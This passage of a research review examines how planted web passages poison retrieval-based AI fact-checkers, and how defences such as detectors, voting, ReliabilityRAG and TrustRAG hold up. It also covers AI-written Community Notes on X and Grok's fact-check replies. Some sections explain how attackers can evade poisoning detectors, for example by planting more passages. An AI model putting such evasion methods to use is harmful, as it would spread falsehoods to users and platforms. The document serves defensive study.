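| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 6 chatbots | 15 state-backed stories, neutral and leading questions | No challenge to the story at all | 7% |
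| Full Fact | From February 2026 | 5 models | Claims under review, neutral questions | Major errors listed | 39, total answers unknown |
| Lin and Blachez | August 2026 | 7 Chinese chatbots | 10 pro-China claims | False answers and refusals | 53% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | 10 chatbots | 10 news claims, three prompt types | False answers | 35% |
| The Decoder | March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 Pravda stories | False answers | 33.5% |
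| Alyukov and colleagues | April 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 yes-or-no questions | Answers confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | October 2025 | 4 chatbots | 15 questions on Ukraine in five languages | Russian state sources cited | 18% |

Journalists have misread these figures as the share of all chatbot answers that are false. Euronews, for example, stated in the headline of Desmarais's *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* that one in three AI answers are false. NewsGuard's 35% applies only to questions about ten falsehoods that its analysts picked because they were spreading. If one question in a thousand (an invented figure) concerned such a falsehood, and chatbots repeated it 35% of the time, these errors would make up about one answer in 2,900.

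NewsGuard's average also gives every chatbot equal weight, so Pi's 57% counts as much as the figure for ChatGPT, which has far more users. Some audits, by contrast, make error rates look too low because they don't count errors outside the tested story. NPR judged only the gist of each answer. In Full Fact's test, one Gemini model correctly found no reports that Prince William had challenged London's mayor, then added a false story about the King doing something similar.

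Error rates also vary across studies of more ordinary questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested general questions from American voters and found that 6% of the English answers were inaccurate and another 6% outdated. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for the election. GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Muse Spark. States United's *AI and Elections* reports an error rate of zero on its own voter questions, though ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, according to CyberScoop. In a study by the company Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

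So the reported rate of factual error on the same subject in the same year ranges from zero to 36%. Questions about when the polls open are much easier to answer than questions about a campaign controversy, and leaving out a deadline may count as an error in one study but not in another. Error rates for news questions also depend on what counts as an error. Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* describes a study in which about 45% of answers had a significant problem, but the most common problem was poor sourcing, which can occur even when the statement is true.

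Measuring how often chatbots repeat false claims in everyday use would require a sample of users' questions, with each chatbot weighted by its use. Only the chatbot companies have those records. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that the companies release aggregated usage data, which would at least show how often people ask about the stories that auditors choose.

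## Defences and how well they work

The operator of a fact-checking system can defend against poisoned content before the model reads it, while the model reaches a verdict, or after the verdict is out. Researchers usually test defences against existing attacks. These tests can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker who has studied the defence may find a way round it.

### Choosing what the system may read

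The simplest defence is an allowlist of publishers that the operator approves. The retriever searches only their pages, so the model gets fewer passages from better sources. Curated fact-checks greatly improved accuracy in the study that Stanford summarised, but nobody tried to poison that collection, so the gain doesn't measure resistance to attack.

An allowlist makes a planted passage less likely to reach the model, but it doesn't make the model better at rejecting one that does. Wu and colleagues consider their attack practical wherever a knowledge base draws on sources that anyone can edit. Wikipedia is an obvious candidate for most allowlists, and it has carried biased articles and links to the Pravda network. How much an allowlist harms fact-checking when the evidence is clean depends on the subject. It may exclude nothing needed to check a claim about a national election, but it may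 exclude the only page that mentions a claim about a village council.

Scoring publishers is less drastic, because the system keeps every page and gives the model an assessment of its publisher. In Ge and colleagues' tests, this raised macro F1 by at most 4.3 points. It might help more against an attack like ADMIT. Wu and colleagues' planted passages had no publisher or date, and a supposedly leaked ministry report would probably look less convincing on an unknown website.

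### Detecting planted text

A detector examines the retrieved passages and removes any that look planted. Wu and colleagues tried FakeWatch, a classifier trained on election news from established outlets and misinformation from flagged sources. It flagged 53 of 2,000 planted passages and 2 of 2,000 genuine ones. Using it would have removed almost no genuine evidence but left more than 97% of the planted passages in place.

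They also tried 15 anomaly detectors, which look for passages that differ from the rest, on 100 planted and 100 genuine passages from FEVER. The best was right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is slightly inflated because it is the highest of 15 scores on one small sample. If the errors fell equally on both kinds of passage, the detector would discard about a third of the genuine evidence.

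The planted passages had no common style for a detector to learn. For the false claim that KFC has no store in Kentucky, one model wrote a breaking-news report with an invented quotation from the chief executive, and another cited an invented state regulation. Planted passages also shared about as many words with genuine passages as genuine passages did with each other.

Some detectors ignore the wording and look at the retriever's scores. A passage written for one question often matches it much more closely than ordinary passages do, which leaves a gap in the scores. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, set such a detector to raise a false alarm on about 1% of clean questions and had the system abstain whenever the detector flagged a question. They used factual questions, five retrieved passages and the PoisonedRAG attack. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two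 facts, the detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of 96 that used five. On Natural Questions, a simpler set, it caught 32 of 64 with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five.

This is probably because five planted passages can fill all five places, so none stands out. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could defeat it by planting more text, which they might have done anyway.

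Researchers have tested a few filters against attackers who knew about them. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes one called RAGuard, unrelated to the Reddit benchmark of the same name. Its designers had GPT-4 paraphrase the planted texts and people rewrite them by hand, and they report that the filter remained highly effective on five datasets. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) also includes attackers who adapt to its filter. But rewording is a fairly mild adaptation, and a determined attacker could design the text to evade the filter from the start.

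### Isolating passages and voting

One false passage can outweigh several genuine ones when a model reads them together, so another approach is to have the model read them separately. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called RobustRAG that does this. In its basic form, the model answers from each retrieved passage separately, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own answer, and the system then combines the answers.

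For a fact-checker with three possible verdicts, combining the answers can be a simple vote. Suppose the retriever returns k passages, m of them planted. Among the k − m genuine passages, a vote for the leading verdict and b for the runner-up. The attacker's best move is to give all m planted votes to the runner-up, so the leader is certain to win if

a > b + m

With one planted passage among ten, a genuine vote of six to two for the correct verdict is safe, because the attacker can only make it six to three. If m of the k passages are planted and every genuine passage votes correctly, the correct verdict wins when m < k/2, so a vote over ten passages could still be correct with four planted ones. But many genuine passages don't settle the claim. If only u of them do, and all u are right, the correct verdict wins only when u > m.

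Xiang and colleagues certify a question when they can prove that the planted passages could not make the answer wrong, whatever text they contained. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and the question in advance. It requires a limit on how many planted passages the retriever returns, and it can cover a question only if useful genuine passages outnumber the planted ones. They argue that otherwise even a person couldn't answer correctly from the passages alone.

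The tests used 100 questions from each of several sets, with ten passages from Google Search and at most one planted passage. The multiple-choice questions about current events are the closest to fact-checking, because the model picks from a fixed list. Llama 2 7B got 79% of these right with no defence and 78% with voting, and the guarantee covered 69%.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "Mount Everest". For these, one version of RobustRAG counts keywords and keeps those that appear in enough of the separate answers. With this defence, Mistral 7B got 71% of the current-events questions right, compared with 69% without it, but the guarantee covered only 38%. The defence reduced the success rate of an actual PoisonedRAG attack from 80% to 15%. Across versions and tasks, RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long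 as the undefended system.

The keyword filter weakens when few passages produce an answer. With ten passages, the settings normally require a keyword to appear in at least two answers, which removes any keyword found only in the planted passage. If five or fewer passages produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so the planted keyword stays in.

A common test for such guarantees uses a single planted passage. *PRA-RAG* (2026) presents another provable defence and by default tests it with 20% of the eight retrieved passages planted, which rounds down to one. Attacks on fact-checkers have used up to five planted passages.

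### When voting helps the attacker

Wu and colleagues tested voting with five planted passages among ten. GPT-4o judged the claim from each passage separately, and the most common verdict became the final one. Voting raised the attack success rate by an average of 21.3 points, from about 68% to about 89%.

Their explanation is that a genuine passage often doesn't settle the claim when a model reads it alone, while a planted passage is written to settle it. The sentence about spring tides at Tuvalu doesn't establish whether the average sea level is rising, so a model that saw only this sentence should answer "not enough information". The invented ministry report gives a direct answer. Several incomplete genuine passages might refute the claim if the model read them together, but in voting it reads each one separately.

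Suppose a system takes one vote from each of ten passages. Three planted passages yield votes for the attacker's verdict, two genuine ones yield votes for the correct verdict that the claim is false, and the other five yield "not enough information". The system will abstain if it counts all the votes, but if it drops undecided answers first, as RobustRAG does, it will return the attacker's verdict by three votes to two.

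Wu and colleagues tested voting under hard conditions. Five of the ten passages were planted, so the genuine passages could at best tie the vote, and no certified guarantee would have applied. The result means that an operator who can't limit the number of planted passages may be better off without voting, but it doesn't show that voting would fail against a single planted passage.

Grouping the passages worked better. In one version, the system sorted them into three clusters by the words they shared, judged each cluster as a whole and took a vote. In another, GPT-4o added a passage based only on its training, grouped all the passages, and followed the group to which it assigned the highest confidence. Both methods lowered the attack success rate, but neither stopped the attack. They were tested only against the ordinary ADMIT attack, which had not been adapted to either method.

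### Graphs, memory and debate

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of counting votes. The model again answers from each passage separately, and a smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of passages in which no two answers contradict each other, and the main model reads only those passages, together.

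When two consistent sets of passages are equally large, the system selects the one whose passages the search engine ranked higher. In one example, two of five passages are planted, and the largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The system selects the set with passage 3.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, given ten passages per question. The attack was an instruction hidden in the passage ranked first or last. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements.

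| Defence | No attack | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on clean evidence by only 0.6 points. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the contradiction checker seldom makes mistakes. The checker it used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70.2% accurate on a deliberately difficult one, so it might miss a contradiction in a carefully written planted passage. The system also drops passages that don't answer the question before it checks for contradictions. If most of the genuine passages are dropped, the planted ones can outnumber the rest, which is also a weakness of voting.

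Researchers disagree about whether to trust search rankings. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because they assume an attacker can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues reply, in effect, that search companies have fought manipulation for more than twenty years, so a high rank is hard to fake. That seems right for well-covered subjects, but in a data void a planted page may rank first because it has no competition.

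TrustRAG also uses what the model learned in training. It filters out suspicious passages and then has the model compare the rest with that knowledge. Dahal and Xiong tested adapted versions of TrustRAG and RobustRAG's keyword method on Llama 3 8B, along with a simple instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The attack was not tailored to any of these defences. The table gives their results on Natural Questions with one planted passage, as judged by GPT-4o mini.

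| Defence | Attacked answers endorsing the false answer (of 100) | Clean answers judged correct (of 200) | Clean answers left undecided (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 92 | 66 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 55 | 83 | 56 |
| Keyword voting | 20 | 71 | 77 |
| TrustRAG | 7 | 45 | 139 |

The instruction to be cautious made the model more likely to endorse the false answer. The effect was larger on HotpotQA, where endorsements rose from 35 to 61. A general warning may be of little use if the model can't tell which passage it applies to.

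TrustRAG resisted the attack best, but it is unclear how much it worsens answers when nothing is poisoned. In that case, the judge confirmed half as many answers as it did with no defence and could not decide on most of the others. Many of the undecided answers may have been vague but harmless. TrustRAG also did well when five planted passages could fill every retrieval slot. Little or no genuine evidence would have been left, so the model presumably relied on what it had learned in training, which would not help with a rumour that started later.

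A defence can also cause errors. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses and added it to 20 others, so a count based on matching words showed no benefit. When Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of responses, they found that 16 of the removals were real improvements and only 6 of the additions were real failures. In the other 14 additions, the model had mentioned the false answer to question or reject it.

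Having several models check one another has been less successful so far. Korn's debate system got 56.6% of questions right on clean evidence, compared with 92.0% for a single search. The attack succeeded on 45.5% of the questions that the debate system had answered correctly without an attack, about the same rate as for his agent that could keep searching. The attacker had not tailored the passage to either design. The debates also used 72% of the computing time in an experiment comparing four designs, partly because the copies of the model ran one after another.

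### Tracing a wrong verdict

Once somebody knows a verdict is wrong, the operator can look for the passage that caused it. The basic method is to remove passages, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Dahal and Xiong did this on Natural Questions with five planted passages. The attack produced 90 false answers that had not appeared with clean evidence, and removing all the planted passages eliminated 87 of them.

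The researchers knew which passages to remove, but an operator wouldn't. Removing passages one at a time might not work. In 91 of the 92 responses that contained the attacker's answer, at least one planted passage could produce it on its own. If several of the five planted passages could do this, removing just one would not change the answer. Testing each passage separately would avoid this problem.

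Even a removal test can miss a falsehood that depends on two passages. Dahal and Xiong planted passages meant to mislead only in combination with genuine text. Among 311 questions, they found seven where the false answer needed both, and in those cases a removal test would implicate the genuine passage as well as the planted one. They found no such cases with a larger Llama model. Dahal and Xiong also cite two dedicated tools. RAGOrigin estimates how much each text contributed to a misleading answer, and TRACE measures the influence of individual tokens.

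An operator who owns the knowledge base can delete a poisoned passage, but on the open web an operator can only block the page, and copies may remain elsewhere.

### Abstention and human review

If a system can't resolve a conflict, it can abstain or pass the claim to a person. Suppose ten of 10,000 claims are under attack from one planted passage each. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the retrieval-score detector would make the system abstain on about 100 ordinary claims to stop at most ten attacks. That may be acceptable, but most of the abstentions would have nothing to do with poisoning.

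Wei and colleagues list auditable human review as an open challenge for the field. A reviewer needs to see the evidence, because the model's justification may not reveal the problem. In every successful attack that Wu and colleagues recorded, the justification stated the attacker's verdict. They did not test whether people would have found the planted passages credible.

Evidence on how well people judge misleading content is thin and mixed. In Zeng and colleagues' small test, people handled misleading posts better than models did, but in Ge and colleagues' study, people were right only about half the time when web pages conflicted. Sending difficult claims to human reviewers will probably catch some errors, but a reviewer who has only a few minutes and the same pages as the model could be fooled too. Giving reviewers time to contact the supposed source, such as the ministry, would help more.

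### Asking the model to look again

Someone using a public chatbot can't change its sources or add a filter, but can ask a follow-up question. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that he asks chatbots to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources again and summarising them. He finds the second answer is usually better.

In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield bases this advice on more than a thousand tests he ran while working with Google on teaching material for its AI Mode search. Nearly any neutral follow-up improved the answers. He graded them with an automatic rater he built himself, so the finding is promising but less firm than one from a controlled study with human graders.

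Caulfield recommends asking for evidence on both sides. Willison (2025), a blogger who writes about language models, describes one of Caulfield's examples, a photograph said to show a woman named Shirley Slade. Google's AI Mode usually handled this misinformation correctly but occasionally accepted it. When Caulfield asked for the evidence for and against the photograph being real, the response began without taking a side and concluded that the photograph was fake.

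Caulfield has also built the request into a longer prompt called Deep Background, whose second round tests the answer from the first. In a check on the running order of a 2024 ceremony, the second round mostly strengthened the original answer. It also raised the possibility that PolitiFact had confused the order in which names were announced with the order of presentation.

Asking the model to check again should help most when it misread good evidence or stopped searching too soon. It is unlikely to help much if the new search returns the same planted pages, as happened with Wu and colleagues' agent. But the follow-up takes the user only a few seconds and may turn up a source that the model missed the first time.

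### Few sources or many

An operator who trusts only a few publishers gives attackers fewer places to plant text, but can check fewer new and local claims. Suppose an allowlist contains evidence on 600 of 1,000 claims, and the open web contains evidence on those and 300 more. For the additional 300, the operator can abstain or let the system use unvetted pages. If the system would judge 75% of them correctly, using those pages adds 225 correct verdicts and 75 wrong ones. Using them is worthwhile only if a wrong verdict does less than three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

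The 75% figure is invented, and an attacker could lower it. The extra claims would often be ones with little reliable material about them, where the model's own answer would be uncertain. Planted passages worked best on claims like these in Wu and colleagues' tests.

A reasonable compromise is to search the approved publishers first, search the open web only when they have nothing relevant, and tell the user when an answer depends on unvetted pages. This would keep most planted pages out of checks on well-covered claims while still letting the system check other claims. The list of approved publishers would need to extend well beyond large English-language outlets, because the only article debunking a story may be in another language.

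## Where model verdicts enter content moderation

A social media platform may use a model's verdict to attach a warning to a post, show the post to fewer people or remove it. At Meta and X, though, models mostly select posts, match copies and draft text, while people still judge what is false or misleading.

### From a doubtful post to a decision

A platform first has to find posts that may be false, for example through users' reports. It can then look for an earlier fact-check of the same claim. If one exists, its verdict can cover the new post. Otherwise, someone has to reach a new verdict. Based on the verdict, the platform can add a label or a note with context, show the post to fewer people, remove it, or leave it alone.

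Meta still works with professional fact-checkers outside the United States. They reach the verdict, and automated systems then find copies of the debunked claim and can label them immediately (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). The software checks whether two posts make the same claim, but not whether the claim is true. Meta reported fact-checking labels on about 49 million pieces of content in the EU in 2025, and the number is probably that large mainly because of automated matching.

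When this programme also ran in the United States, a "false" rating reduced a post's reach. Fact-checkers did not remove posts or punish accounts. Derechos Digitales' *Comentarios a Consejo Asesor de Contenido de Meta sobre notas comunitarias* (2025) points out that Meta has always decided itself what to remove, under its own rules.

### Meta replaces its American fact-checkers

In January 2025, days before Donald Trump's second term began, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its US fact-checking partnerships. Meta replaced them with Community Notes, a system modelled on X's, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Testing began that March, and three weeks later Meta published the first notes and closed the American fact-checking programme.

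Under the new system, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta states on its *Community Notes* page that it "does not decide what gets rated or written". A note doesn't lower a post's distribution, and each copy of a post needs its own note.

In September 2025 Meta reported that 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, and that about 6% of them, roughly 900, had appeared. A year later it reported more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes. Mündges compares the 50,000 with the 49 million European labels, but the comparison is rough because the 49 million includes copies that software labelled and covers a different market. Meta also reportedly said that contributors "produced" the 50,000 notes, so they may not all have appeared in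 public.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, tested this more directly by looking for notes on the Instagram posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% for X. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. Meta replied that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under the old American programme. Both statements can be true, because volunteers and professionals may choose different posts.

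In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Fact-checking continues there during the test, and the public can't yet see the notes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation policies, has urged the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

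TikTok and YouTube have also adopted approaches similar to Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) mention this in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X's own notes team, but don't say whether models draft notes at either company.

### How X's AI writers work

X has allowed AI systems to propose Community Notes since September 2025. The 2025 paper *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed the design, in which both people and models write notes but only people rate them. X shows raters a label on AI-written notes.

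Before raters see a new AI writer's notes, the writer has to pass three checks on its latest 50 drafts. At least 95% must contain working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment or abuse. For the third check, a model scores whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks directly tests whether a note is true or its source is reliable, so a note based on a planted page could pass all three.

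After that, the number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its recent record:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes counted

Suppose X counts 100 of a writer's notes, of which 15 are helpful, five are unhelpful and 80 are undecided. The hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500.

The most prolific AI writer is the Community Writer, which X's team runs on two Grok models. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared publicly. The table shows how models and people divide the work.

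| Stage | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding posts | Predicts which posts will earn a helpful note and skips most of the others | Request notes, or ask Grok whether a post is true |
| Drafting | Searches the web and X, then writes a note or declines | Suggest sources when they request a note |
| Filtering | Rejects drafts that seem unhelpful, repetitive or badly sourced | Nothing |
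| Rating | Withdraws notes that early ratings suggest will fail | Rate the notes |
| Display | Combines the ratings by a fixed rule | Nothing further |

Most of the selection happens before any rater is involved. Over 28 days, the largest feed that X supplies to AI writers contained 682,889 posts. One model kept 116,649, and the writing models drafted notes for 76,787. After filtering, the Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and 946 posts ended up with one of its notes on display.

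People rate the notes that a model submits, but nobody has to review its decision to skip a post. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written successful notes, and the model's selection reduced that share to 55.8%. This loss is limited because a skipped post can return in a smaller feed as more users ask about it, and human contributors can write a note on any post.

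X also has a feature called Collaborative Notes, in which an experienced contributor flags a post and a model drafts the note. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how raters then suggest changes and the model revises its draft. A model also estimates the note's accuracy before publication.

### The rating rule

X doesn't simply count votes, because a large group with one political view could then push its own notes through. Its algorithm instead tries to separate a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. In simplified form, it models each rating as

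rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm counts a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It infers raters' viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, assigning negative numbers to those who tend to lean left and positive numbers to those who tend to lean right.

Suppose the overall average is 0.5 and two equally generous raters have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If the first rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, a note viewpoint of −0.5 explains both ratings, and the note's helpfulness is 0. If both rate it 1, the note's viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. X displays a note when its helpfulness passes a threshold, which in practice takes at least ten ratings.

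The rule measures agreement between people who usually disagree, which is related to truth but not the same. It can keep an accurate note off a post because one side dislikes it. It could also approve a false note if the source convinced raters on both sides. The best evidence that false notes are rarely approved is a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate, as Miller and colleagues report. That study dates from 2024, before X allowed AI to write notes.

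Waiting for agreement also takes time. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. Historically, notes that did appear came after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place.

### How AI-drafted notes fare

Two studies of AI-written notes reached opposite results on the share that appeared publicly.

| Study | Period | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
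|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers all 31,464 notes that AI writers produced in those seven months. Its comparison with human writers favours the AI writers, because 17.6% of the human notes described a post as "not misleading", and X never displays such notes. Leaving them out would raise the share of human notes displayed to about 10.8%, still well below the AI writers' 18.0%. The comparison is also imperfect because the two groups wrote about different posts.

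In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, which could explain why fewer of the AI notes appeared.

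The people who did rate the AI notes liked them better. Politically neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher on a 0-to-1 scale, although the advantage nearly disappeared among right-leaning raters. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had a higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters' opinions are only indirect evidence of accuracy, and neither study had experts check whether the notes were true.

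A few AI systems now write a large share of the notes that users see. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, no human had proposed a note for 42% of the posts that displayed one. If one widely used AI writer tends to rely on a certain kind of bad source, many notes could contain the same mistake, and the volunteers who rate them would be the main protection.

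### Asking Grok under a post

Anyone on X can also tag Grok in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Grok answers in public, usually within minutes, and no person approves the answer first. The answer is advisory and does not add a note to the post. However, X treats the question as a sign that the post may need a note, and may pass the post to AI writers.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in an early version of *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a higher share, 17.8%, in a sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from spring 2025. The two shares aren't directly comparable because the second study included every language and used a model to classify the purpose of each request.

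*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites revised results from a study by Renault and colleagues, in which Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other. Across 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap was wider in the early version of the study, which covered 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5% of those posts and Perplexity on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. These figures don't measure Grok's accuracy, because experts could not agree on a verdict for many of the posts.

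Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both checked, and opposite ratings, one true and one false, to 13.6%.

Wack and Warren followed 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Only 3.3% displayed a Community Note, so Grok gave the only public answer from either system on most of these posts. Grok rated as true 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict. X has no way to display notes confirming that a post is accurate, although contributors had written 2,981 of them on these posts.

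Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest gave no evidence. If a planted page had influenced one of these answers, a reader would usually have had no way to notice.

Grok's main advantage over notes is speed. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, it replied in a median of 2.68 minutes, whereas the first helpful note took a median of 21 hours from the time of the post. But the median Grok reply had only 44 views, so most replies, right or wrong, reach few people.

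Grok may also draw volunteers away from Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. That trend was based on only three months of earlier data, so other changes on the platform could explain some of the fall.

### Errors in a fast-moving war

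DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts from the first days of the conflict in June 2025. One AI-generated video supposedly showing a destroyed airport in Tel Aviv received more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times.

Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies accepted that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others denied this, sometimes within the same minute, or placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. After that, Grok's replies became more accurate and cited the note 67 times when calling the video fake, though some still described the footage as real.

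These errors did not require anyone to plant evidence. When asked about another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok relied on accurate reports of real strikes from outlets such as CNN and wrongly concluded that the footage was authentic. Its answers were more cautious about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, with more than 170 consistently stating that it could not verify the story.

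During the same conflict, the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X confirmed a false claim that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran, according to NewsGuard. Perplexity's reply referred to "multiple credible reports". These examples are from mid-2025, and newer versions of the bots may do better.

The airport video shows how much a note can help a model, but notes and Grok are now less independent of each other. X's Community Writer uses Grok models to draft notes, so Grok may cite as outside evidence a note that another version of Grok wrote. Human raters have to approve the note first, but if they miss an error, a reader could mistake two related answers for two separate checks.

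### Fact-checkers' tools and the supply of fact-checks

Professional fact-checkers use AI to monitor far more material than they could read themselves. Full Fact (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations in 30 countries have used its tools. During the 2024 British election campaign, the tools processed 142,909 articles, social media posts and other items, totalling more than 136 million words. Full Fact spent more than 450 hours monitoring and produced about 217 verdicts, or roughly one for every 660 items. Software that helps staff find claims to check carries less risk than software that publishes verdicts, because a person can discard a bad suggestion before readers see it.

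AI note writers rely on published fact-checks. In the R Street Institute's data, the sources they cited most included Reuters, the BBC, Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact. Human contributors seem to cite fact-checks less. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions an earlier study in which only 1.2% of the links in notes led to fact-checking sites. A decline in professional fact-checking could therefore harm AI-drafted notes more than human ones, even though platforms may see notes as a substitute for professional fact-checking.

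Full Fact warns that growing political, legal and economic pressure on fact-checkers could reduce the supply of reliable information. Fewer published fact-checks would probably leave more data voids for planted pages to fill. Chatbots rejected fabrications more often when a fact-checker had already debunked them, but nobody has shown how much the closure of Meta's American fact-checking programme has changed models' verdicts.

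### Pravda links in Community Notes

The clearest sign of planted material reaching a moderation system comes from X. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) identified 153 Community Notes that referred to Pravda network sites between late 2023 and early 2025. Most cited the sites to debunk them or point out their links to Russian propaganda. About 110 supplied counter-evidence, and about 70 described material as fake or fabricated. Other notes used Pravda pages to justify pro-Kremlin claims, but DFRLab gives no count of these and doesn't report how many passed the rating rule and appeared in public.

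All 153 notes date from before X admitted AI writers, so they show that people brought Pravda links into the notes system but are not evidence that a model trusted them. CheckFirst, DFRLab's partner in the study, criticises Community Notes for failing to deal with the network's spread on X. CheckFirst's sample contained 2,018 posts promoting the main Pravda site between January and early March 2025 alone, far more than the number of notes written over the whole period. Many of those posts may have had too few readers to attract a note.

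The documented failures are missing notes on debunked posts, false confirmations from Grok and Perplexity, and some notes that cited propaganda as evidence. A planted page might also lead an AI writer to draft a false note that raters then approve, but this is only an inference. The Community Writer searches the open web, and its prompt can include sources that X users have suggested, so a planted page could reach it. Miller and colleagues' evaluation covered ratings, speed and reach, but not resistance to planted evidence.

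There appears to be no public case in which planted evidence changed a platform's decision to label, demote or remove a post. Outsiders would find such a case hard to spot, because they would need a record of what the model or reviewer had read. X makes this easier than most companies do by publishing its notes, their ratings and the Community Writer's code. Researchers could start by checking whether any of the AI-written notes that X has displayed cite pages from known propaganda networks.

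## How wrong verdicts become wrong moderation decisions

Estimates of how much planted evidence could damage moderation rely on arithmetic and on experiments with people who read AI verdicts, because there is no public case to study.

### Why fewer than half the flags may be right

In a hypothetical case, a checker reviews a million posts, 5% of which are false. It flags 90% of the false posts and 5% of the true ones. That is 45,000 of the 50,000 false posts and 47,500 of the 950,000 true ones, so only 48.6% of its flags are correct.

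The checker's overall accuracy is 94.75%, slightly worse than the 95% it would get by flagging nothing. True posts outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on true posts produces more wrong flags than right ones.

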